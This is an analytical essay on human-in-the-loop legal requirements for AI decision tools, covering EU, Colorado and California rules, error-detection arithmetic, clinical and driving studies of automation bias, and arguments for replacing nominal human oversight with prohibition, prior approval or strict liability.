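# Arguments for abandoning human-in-the-loop requirements where overseers demonstrably fail

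## What do human-in-the-loop laws require, and what would abandoning them mean?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal rule that a person must check, approve or be able to override an AI system's individual decisions. Legislators apply such rules to uses of AI that they consider risky but do not want to forbid, such as hiring, lending, policing and welfare. Under such a rule, an organisation may use the system only if a person oversees its decisions in the required way.

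A hypothetical benefits agency buys a tool that decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 5,000 of them wrong. The law allows the agency to use it because a caseworker looks at every claim and can change the result before the letter goes out. To test the caseworkers, the agency slips claims with known errors into their queue, and they correct one in ten. If that rate holds for ordinary claims, 4,500 wrong decisions a year go out with a caseworker's approval.

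The law allowed the tool on the condition that a person be involved, but that person's involvement has turned out to have very little effect. The agency could give the caseworkers more time and test again. It could also change nothing, since the caseworker's presence already meets the legal requirement. Or legislators could conclude that this presence was never a good reason to allow the tool, and look for a different control.

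The overseer is the person such a rule assigns to check the system's output, in this case the caseworker. The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, here the software company that sold the tool. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on people or cases, here the agency. EU law uses "provider" and "deployer" in roughly these senses, while Colorado law calls the provider a "developer".

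### Three kinds of requirement

The wording of these laws varies. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk-assessment tools. Green sorted them by their main safeguard. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion over the outcome, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The survey concerns government algorithms and is several years old, so it is a better guide to the types of rule than to how common each type is today.

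The best-known limit on solely automated decisions is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 22(3) adds a right to human intervention. Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa also prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them with protections for the people concerned.

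The provision restricts only solely automated decisions. A refusal of benefits plainly has legal effects, so the agency's tool could not send out refusals on its own unless one of the exceptions applied. If a caseworker has to send each refusal, then on the letter of the provision the decision is no longer solely automated, and the restriction does not apply, whatever the caseworker actually does. Green therefore sees the restriction as an incentive to add reviewers who merely rubber-stamp decisions.

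The documents that require discretion give a person the final say. Canada's directive on automated decision-making is the clearest example. It requires a human to make the final decision where a federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact. Most of the documents in this group concern American tools that score defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again, or children on how likely the authorities are to remove them from home. The supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, both allowed judges to consult such scores in sentencing because the judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. The human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, defended its child-welfare tool on the same ground, saying that supervisors had full discretion over which reports to follow up. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the score was imperfect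 but permitted its use because a judge would be there to correct for its flaws.

Laws and guidance call for "meaningful" human involvement out of concern that a person may be present but contribute nothing. Washington State permits its agencies to base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". European data protection authorities, in joint guidance on the GDPR, ruled out oversight that is a "token gesture", and the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. Green found that none of these documents precisely defines "meaningful", though some elements recur. The overseer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information instead of relying on the output.

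The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, belongs in this company, and it divides the work between provider and deployer. Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it;
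- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes tools that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so a European version of the invented agency would fall under both articles. McClune (2026) slightly overstates the problem in *AI’s human in the loop means you* by complaining that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty, since Article 26 does list qualifications. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer has to catch.

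These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). For AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. For about another year, a European benefits agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR but not with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

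### How the law already treats nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when the overseer lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change outcomes. Courts and regulators have grown less willing to accept nominal oversight.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22(1) where the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only passed on information and that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision, because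 the applicant could then get no explanation from the bank, which did not know how the score was produced, or from SCHUFA, which had supposedly decided nothing.

The SCHUFA ruling suggests that Article 22 may still apply to the benefits agency's decisions, despite the caseworker's involvement, if the caseworker nearly always follows the tool. How far the ruling extends is debatable, because the court set no threshold for strong reliance and its case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, whereas the agency's caseworkers and tool are in the same organisation.

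The European Commission has taken a similar line in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to Bauer, a compliance consultant, under the draft adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. The draft was out for consultation until 23 June 2026, and such guidelines do not bind courts even in final form. Bauer adds that a regulator can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily tell whether that person is able to override the system.

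Colorado has turned the same suspicion into a rule of evidence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. Its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor running a benefits tool better than a state agency. A tool materially influences a decision if its output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Deployers must give notice that they use the tool, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer human review on request where that is commercially reasonable. A deployer could try to avoid these duties by arguing that the score did not matter because a person made the decision.

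The state's attorney general closed off much of that argument in rules adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central provision. An output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person is presumed to be a material influence if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision, and merely seeing the score is enough to trigger the presumption. The deployer can rebut it with evidence that whoever made the decision independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time, authority and expertise to do so, or decided against the output.

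In the rules' worked example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by producing evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offered two versions for comment. Both contained the same presumption but differed in how a deployer could escape it. Under the stricter version, the output had to be a trifling or incidental factor, and good evidence of this would be that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before the output became available. Under the looser version, the output could not be a substantial factor, and the relevant evidence was the decision-maker's independent analysis,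 authority and knowledge of the subject. The evidence that Staney lists from the adopted text mostly follows the looser version, but adds a requirement of adequate time. Time, authority and expertise show only that a person could have formed their own judgment, whereas a judgment recorded in advance would have shown what it was.

The statute also defines "meaningful human review", which people may request after an adverse decision. Green could not find such a definition in 2022. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must have training and enough information about the output's purpose, limits and main factors. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". Under the November rules, the deployer has 45 days to finish the review, and AI may not assist in it.

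As of early December 2026, the rules were not yet final, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers get 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether the decision was good.

California still gives human review more legal weight. Its privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, apply only where a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A glance at the output is no longer enough,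 but if the reviewer meets these requirements, the regulations on automated decisions do not apply to that decision at all.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, California's No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it will stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay that draws on law firms' readings of the bill. Supporting information can include managers' evaluations, personnel records, work samples or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The worker learns about the system's role afterwards, in a written notice. Penalties run to $500 per violation,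 and workers cannot sue under the Act.

This requires more of the overseer than a signature. SmarterArticles doubts that it requires enough, citing Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told US labour officials that its productivity system generated warnings and terminations automatically, without input from supervisors. Amazon later objected that supervisors could override the process. Both statements can be true, since an override changes nothing if nobody uses it. Corroboration should help when the supporting evidence comes from another source, such as a witness, but it will help much less when the personnel file consists largely of figures from the same monitoring system.

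These newer tests mostly examine whether the overseer has authority, training, time and access to other evidence, all of which an employer or agency can document. None requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs the overseer catches, so the caseworkers at the benefits agency could satisfy every test and still miss nine errors in ten.

### Two meanings of "abandon"

Abandoning human-in-the-loop requirements can mean removing the overseer. The agency reassigns its caseworkers, and the tool decides all 100,000 claims alone. This saves money, but the tool still makes 5,000 errors, and the 500 that the caseworkers used to correct now reach claimants too. Accuracy would improve only if the caseworkers had also been changing more than 500 correct decisions a year to wrong ones.

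It can also mean that legislators stop treating a caseworker's approval as a reason to permit the tool or to excuse the company that sold it, and put a stricter control in its place. The caseworkers may well stay, because they can be useful in other ways, such as talking to claimants and tracking down missing documents, but the agency cannot cite their presence as evidence that the tool is fit to use. Green's position is close to this. He rejects both government dependence on autonomous algorithmic judgments and a general ban on government algorithms. He would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before they use it.

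The following sections are mainly about abandonment in this legal sense and consider three replacements. Prohibition would bar the agency from using the tool for these decisions. Prior approval would bar it from doing so until a public body had examined evidence about the tool and authorised its use. Strict liability would let the agency use the tool but make the software company liable for harm caused by wrong decisions, without claimants having to prove that the company was careless. Each has to be weighed against the more modest option of repairing the oversight by giving caseworkers fewer claims, more time or better information, and then testing whether they catch more errors.

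## What would show that overseers cannot catch errors?

The detection rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that the overseer catches and corrects. A wrongful override occurs when the overseer changes a correct output to a wrong one. A test has to measure both, because an overseer who reverses every yes-or-no decision has a perfect detection rate but also gets wrong every decision that the system got right.

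### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The errors left after review are the ones that the overseer missed plus the ones that the overseer added:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without an overseer the error rate is simply e. The overseer therefore reduces errors only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

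The benefits agency's caseworkers corrected one in ten of the errors planted in their queue. Suppose that this first test used only ten claims, and that in a much larger test they correct 30% of the errors. The larger test also includes claims that the tool decided correctly, and the caseworkers change 2% of those to the wrong decision. Of the 5,000 claims that the tool gets wrong each year, the caseworkers then correct 1,500 and miss 3,500. They also change 1,900 of the 95,000 correct decisions to wrong ones. That leaves 5,400 wrong decisions, compared with 5,000 if the tool had worked alone. To break even, the caseworkers would have to correct 1,900 of the tool's errors, or 38%.

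The break-even point depends heavily on the tool's error rate. If the tool got 10% of claims wrong, a detection rate of 18% would be enough. If it got 2% wrong, the caseworkers would have to catch 98% of its errors. At 1% they could not break even, because they would spoil 1,980 correct decisions and have only 1,000 errors to find. This assumes they still override 2% of correct outputs. People may well defer more to a better tool, but then they will probably catch fewer of its errors too.

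Breaking even is also a low standard. At a detection rate of 40%, reviewing 100,000 claims reduces wrong decisions by only 100, to 4,900. And the formula compares the overseer only with the tool working alone. If caseworkers without any tool would have made 4,000 errors, the reviewed tool is still worse than what it replaced.

So far every error has counted equally, but a wrongly refused claim may leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrongly granted one costs the agency money that it can sometimes recover. Suppose a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm. If the 1,500 errors that the caseworkers correct are all wrongful refusals, and the 1,900 that they add are all undue payments, they prevent 4,500 units of harm and cause 1,900, so the review is worth having. If instead they correct undue payments and turn valid claims into refusals, they prevent 1,500 units and cause 5,700,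 but a single detection rate would not show the difference.

Chance can also mislead a tester. A team that catches 30% of errors in the long run will catch at most one out of ten in about one test in seven, so the agency's first result was weak evidence of a 10% rate. If the law set a pass mark of 38% and the test used 50 seeded errors, the same team would wrongly pass about one time in seven. With 100 seeded errors and a result of 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%, which still includes the break-even point. With 400 seeded errors and the same result, it runs from about 25% to 35%, and the agency can be fairly sure that its caseworkers fall short of that point.

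The wrongful override rate is harder to estimate precisely enough, because in this example each percentage point moves the break-even point by 19 points. If the agency checks 1,000 correct decisions and finds that caseworkers wrongly overrode 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 3%, which would put break-even between 19% and 57%.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends this kind of test, and thresholds at which the machine must defer, to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. In a mammography experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the investigators kept the errors plausible by shifting 30% of the AI's ratings by only one category, and they did not tell the six radiologists. But 30% is a high error rate, and people may look harder when they keep finding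 errors. An agency that seeded errors in one claim in a hundred would avoid that problem, but it would need 40,000 claims, or nearly five months' work, to collect 400 results.

### Experiments with clinicians

In the newest trial, researchers made the AI less accurate while physicians were using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, played 40 recorded heart sounds to 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each participant had to label every recording normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They were told the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

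In the first block the participants averaged 81%, which is worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI made one mistake in that block. By the formula, the participants wrongly overrode between nearly 10% of its correct answers, if they all missed that mistake, and about 21%, if they all caught it. Even the lower figure is far above the 2% assumed for the caseworkers.

In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so the participants' accuracy, 58%, is also their detection rate. With only two labels to choose from, guessing at random would have caught half the errors. The researchers had also paired the sound of one recording with the image of another in this block, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Afterwards six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

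Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this "decide first" group to catch more errors, but in the last block it caught 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer straight away. The "decide first" group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so its members could still hear the difference between a normal and an abnormal heart, but they gave up some of their correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of the 96% they had been promised, though the researchers offer this explanation only tentatively.

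The trial has limits. Few real systems drop from 90% to zero within 40 cases, every participant went through the blocks in the same order, and none could examine a patient. Neely would not expect a claims assessor who approves fifty outputs a day to do better than physicians who know they are in an experiment. Neely may be right about fatigue, but a claims assessor can check the output against documents, while these participants had little beyond the recording.

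In a second study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. The study has a reputation for showing that oversight fails, and Bauer cites it as an example of the AI Act's oversight requirement going wrong, because automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance. But that was 132 of 290 errors in 8,000 readings, so the full results are much more favorable to the overseers.

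Both rates can be calculated from the study's table of outcomes. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians who used it still reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of those. When the AI was right, they reached a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time. With these rates, the formula gives an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 9.1% for the AI alone. A detection rate of only about 7% would have been enough to match the AI alone.

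The AI misled some clinicians. When it was wrong, they were right 67% of the time with it, compared with 77% without it. In later interviews with 20 of the clinicians, none accepted that this had happened to them, which is a reason to test overseers instead of asking them. The conditions should have made errors easier to catch, because the screen showed how confident the AI was in each diagnosis and the clinicians had already seen examples of its mistakes.

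Other studies of medical images have found much lower detection rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI, which the researchers had simulated, was right on the first ten to earn the radiologists' trust and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. When it was right, all three groups were correct about 80% of the time.

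The Radiological Society of North America reports an experiment that varied how the AI explained its diagnoses. "Local" explanations mark the suspicious part of the image, while "global" ones show how the system reaches its diagnoses in general, for instance through similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, physicians were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. When the advice was correct, they were right 92.8% and 85.3% of the time, so they got about 7% and 15% of these cases wrong despite correct advice. At those rates, a physician improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong in more than about 23% of cases with local explanations, or about 36% with global ones, and a system with that many errors would be hard to sell.

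### Is the combination better than the AI alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it is now partly out of date. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is the arrangement most oversight laws are written for.

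On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results varied widely. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 where the AI was better. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

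One set of experiments in the collection shows the pattern clearly because it changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust themselves only if they are good at the task.

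AI systems have improved greatly since 2023, so the averages are a poor guide to today's products. The finding about relative ability may matter more now, since an AI that outperforms its overseer is no longer unusual. Some losses also have causes other than too much trust in the AI. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that information about the patient's circumstances improved performance on average but AI predictions did not, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. They conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to send each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI.

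### Drivers as overseers

All of these are experiments, and most are short. The largest body of evidence from ordinary life concerns drivers. A Level 2 system steers the car and controls its speed while the human driver must watch the road and stay responsible, so the driver is an overseer with seconds to act. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented example. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It excluded 377 of them because the data were inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash.

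In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Fourteen people died in them. For 109 of these crashes the investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

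Five seconds is long enough for an attentive driver to brake. But in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

Many of these drivers were meeting the car's requirements. Earlier in the investigation, Fortune (2022) reported that drivers often had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still took no action. NHTSA also found that drivers crashed while satisfying Autopilot's checks on their engagement. A car can easily detect hands on the wheel, much as an agency can easily document training and authority.

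The record also includes 111 crashes that involved something close to a wrongful override. The driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, for instance by nudging the wheel, while the speed control stayed on. Nobody was then steering, and the car drifted out of its lane.

The crashes show that drivers can miss a hazard in plain view for many seconds, but they don't give a detection rate, because drivers who braked in time do not appear in a file of crashes. The regulator could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla mostly receives data from crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

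NHTSA put much of the blame on the design. It called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems, with weak checks on the driver's attention and few limits on where Autopilot would operate. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The name "Autopilot" also suggested that the driver was not in control.

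Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen these controls through a software update. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cited further crashes after the update and preliminary tests of updated cars, and noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy for a driver to reverse. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026. Its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) states that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars had received the remedy by January 2026, but that figure does not measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

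In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more ambitious system, which also requires a driver to watch the road. The investigation, later upgraded to an engineering analysis, covers how the system performs in glare, fog and other conditions that impair its cameras. In the crashes examined, NHTSA (2026) found that the system did not detect common conditions of this kind, or warn that its cameras were impaired, until immediately before impact, too late for a driver waiting for the warning to act on it.

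New crashes are still being reported, but a single crash adds little to an estimate of how well drivers oversee driver-assistance systems. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a collision in New Jersey in August 2026 that killed the driver of an oncoming car. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla listed driver assistance as engaged in its report to the regulator. Companies must report a fatal crash if such a system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so the report does not establish whether the system caused the crash or whether the driver had a chance to prevent it.

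### Overseers who caught errors

The strongest field evidence that overseers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, where a tool gives screeners a risk score for each report of suspected abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

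The screeners were handling real families' cases, and nobody had told them that they were being tested on the tool's mistakes. They followed correct and miscalculated scores at different rates, which shows that they could tell the two apart to some extent. But that difference doesn't show how many miscalculated scores they missed, and a miscalculated score doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

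Unlike the participants with the heart sounds, the screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so they could judge the case without relying on the score. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also did better when they had more information about the patient. Overseers with other evidence can notice when the output does not fit it, but if they have only the system's inputs, they have to outperform the system at its own task.

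### A workplace, an interface or the task itself

When overseers miss most errors, the problem may be specific to one workplace. Caseworkers at one agency may have too many claims, too little training, or a manager who discourages overrides, while a neighbouring agency does well with the same tool. The problem may instead be the interface, which is how the system presents its output and lets people intervene. Or the task itself may be beyond overseers, because nobody in their position could recognise the errors in time, even with good working conditions and a well-designed interface.

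Overseers can miss errors for several reasons at once. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that decisions depended on how thoroughly people verified the output, and that both organisational and technological design matter for reducing automation bias. A low score in one agency's test therefore shows that the team does not catch the errors with its current screen and caseload. That is reason enough for the agency to stop relying on the team's review, but it does not show that benefits claims are impossible to oversee.

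To find out why overseers miss errors, researchers have to change one thing and hold the rest steady. If the same caseworkers catch far more errors when they have half as many claims to review, the workplace was at fault. In the experiments with birds and hotel reviews, researchers kept the interface the same and changed the task, so they could attribute the difference in results to the task. With hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A better interface would not help them much unless it gave them new information.

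An easier check is to give the cases the AI got wrong to experienced people, without showing them its output or limiting their time. If they also get most of the cases wrong, the task itself is probably too hard. If they get them right, the errors are detectable and something about the review is preventing reviewers from catching them. In the heart-sound trial, participants' unaided accuracy held up and fell only after they saw the AI's answers, so by this standard the task was not impossible. The trial also showed that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, a popular interface change, can fail.

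No experiment can prove that people would fail in every possible workplace and with every interface. The claim that people cannot do the task has to rest on repeated failures under good conditions, in several places and with different designs, and on some explanation of why people cannot see the errors. The driving record provides only part of this evidence. The hazards were visible, and the regulator found that the interface was badly designed, which suggests that a better one would help. But people may be unable to watch a road for hours while a car drives itself nearly perfectly, and then react within seconds. If drivers in the updated cars keep missing hazards as often as before, that second explanation becomes more likely, so the unfinished inquiry into Tesla's recall is relevant to human oversight more broadly.

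## Why might failed oversight count against the requirement itself?

A failed test shows that a particular team of overseers misses too many errors. It takes a further argument to turn that result into a case against the legal requirement. For the benefits agency the argument runs as follows:

1. The law permits the agency to use the tool only because a caseworker is there to correct its errors.
2. Testing shows that the caseworkers do not reduce the number of errors.
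3. The permission has therefore lost its ground.

It follows only that if the agency is to keep using the tool, someone has to give a different reason for allowing it.

Critics can raise three objections to the argument. Legislators may have required a person for some reason other than catching errors. The caseworkers may catch more errors once the agency gives them better conditions. And the tool may deserve permission anyway if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

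### Green's two flaws

Green makes a broader version of this argument about governments and identifies two flaws in their oversight policies. The first is that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. They trust algorithms too much in some cases and override them badly in others. Police officers in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green was writing in 2022, and this flaw may not be universal, since the clinicians reviewing knee scans caught about two thirds of an AI's errors.

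The second flaw is that oversight requirements legitimise systems that officials would otherwise have to improve or refuse. Once a law requires a person to check the output, officials can adopt a tool without settling their doubts about its accuracy or fairness. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics pointed to its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

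Green argues that officials who distrust a tool so much that they want staff to override it regularly should fix it or stop using it. Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output. That gives overseers a reason to disagree more often, whether or not the tool is wrong. If the agency's caseworkers wrongly overrode 3% of correct decisions instead of 2%, they would add 950 errors a year.

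It is hard to prove that officials would have refused a given system if no overseer had been available. Green's best evidence is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained what its permission to use a system depended on. The judge who sentenced Loomis had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process.

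The court disagreed, with no justice dissenting, but attached conditions, which *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, summarises. Officials had to warn judges that the tool's method was proprietary, that nobody had validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies questioned whether it disproportionately rated Black offenders as high-risk. Judges could use a score to decide eligibility for a diversion programme or to set the terms of probation, but not to lengthen or shorten a sentence.

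Green finds the court's reasoning circular. The court praised risk scores for helping judges reach better decisions, yet it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what the judge had already decided. The criticism seems right for the length of a prison term, but it is less persuasive for diversion and probation, where the court did let the score make a difference.

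The warnings were supposed to help judges use their discretion well. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača that tested this kind of warning and found limited effects. Green thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was accurate and fair enough for judges to see at all, and whether any algorithm should alter a sentence.

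Green does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. The answer, Green writes, is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight".

### Why better automation is harder to oversee

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why overseers fail. She was writing about factories, power stations and aircraft, where engineers had automated routine control and left a human operator to deal with anything abnormal. The central irony is that companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

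Bainbridge gave several reasons why human monitoring of automation fails. Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may be rusty when the job is hardest. And if the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no reliable standard by which to reject its decisions, so Bainbridge called monitoring them "an impossible task".

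Some of this applies more to control rooms than to offices, because a caseworker can compare the output with the claimant's documents and does not have to act within seconds. But the point about skill applies to both. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Caseworkers who join the agency after the tool arrives may never have decided a claim on their own, so a detection rate measured in the first year could overstate detection in the fifth.

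Legislators who ignore such problems fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Paul Fitts drew up the original list in 1951 for air traffic control, assigning repetitive tasks to machines and improvisation to people. A legislator who thinks this way sees that an algorithm is fast and consistent but inflexible, adds a flexible person, and expects the strengths of both. The result can just as easily combine their weaknesses, with a slow and inconsistent person approving the decisions of an inflexible machine.

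A human and a machine together can also fail in ways that neither would alone. In 2017 the captain of the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* distrusted a new navigation system that kept malfunctioning, so he ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in very small type. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had been sceptical of the machine, as oversight laws are meant to encourage, but nobody had designed the system to let him act on that scepticism safely.

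Generative AI adds another difficulty. People used to supervise automated processes, but they now increasingly evaluate work that an AI has produced (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues that this shift makes human review incoherent for many police tasks. With a narrow tool, such as one that scores how likely a suspect is to reoffend, the officer only has to decide whether the score makes sense given everything else known about the case, without checking the calculation.

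A general-purpose model that summarises a case file is doing the officer's analysis. To check whether the summary omits something important, the officer has to read the file and work out what matters in it, which is the work the force bought the system to avoid. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force must give up some of the promised savings to get meaningful oversight, or some of the oversight to get the savings.

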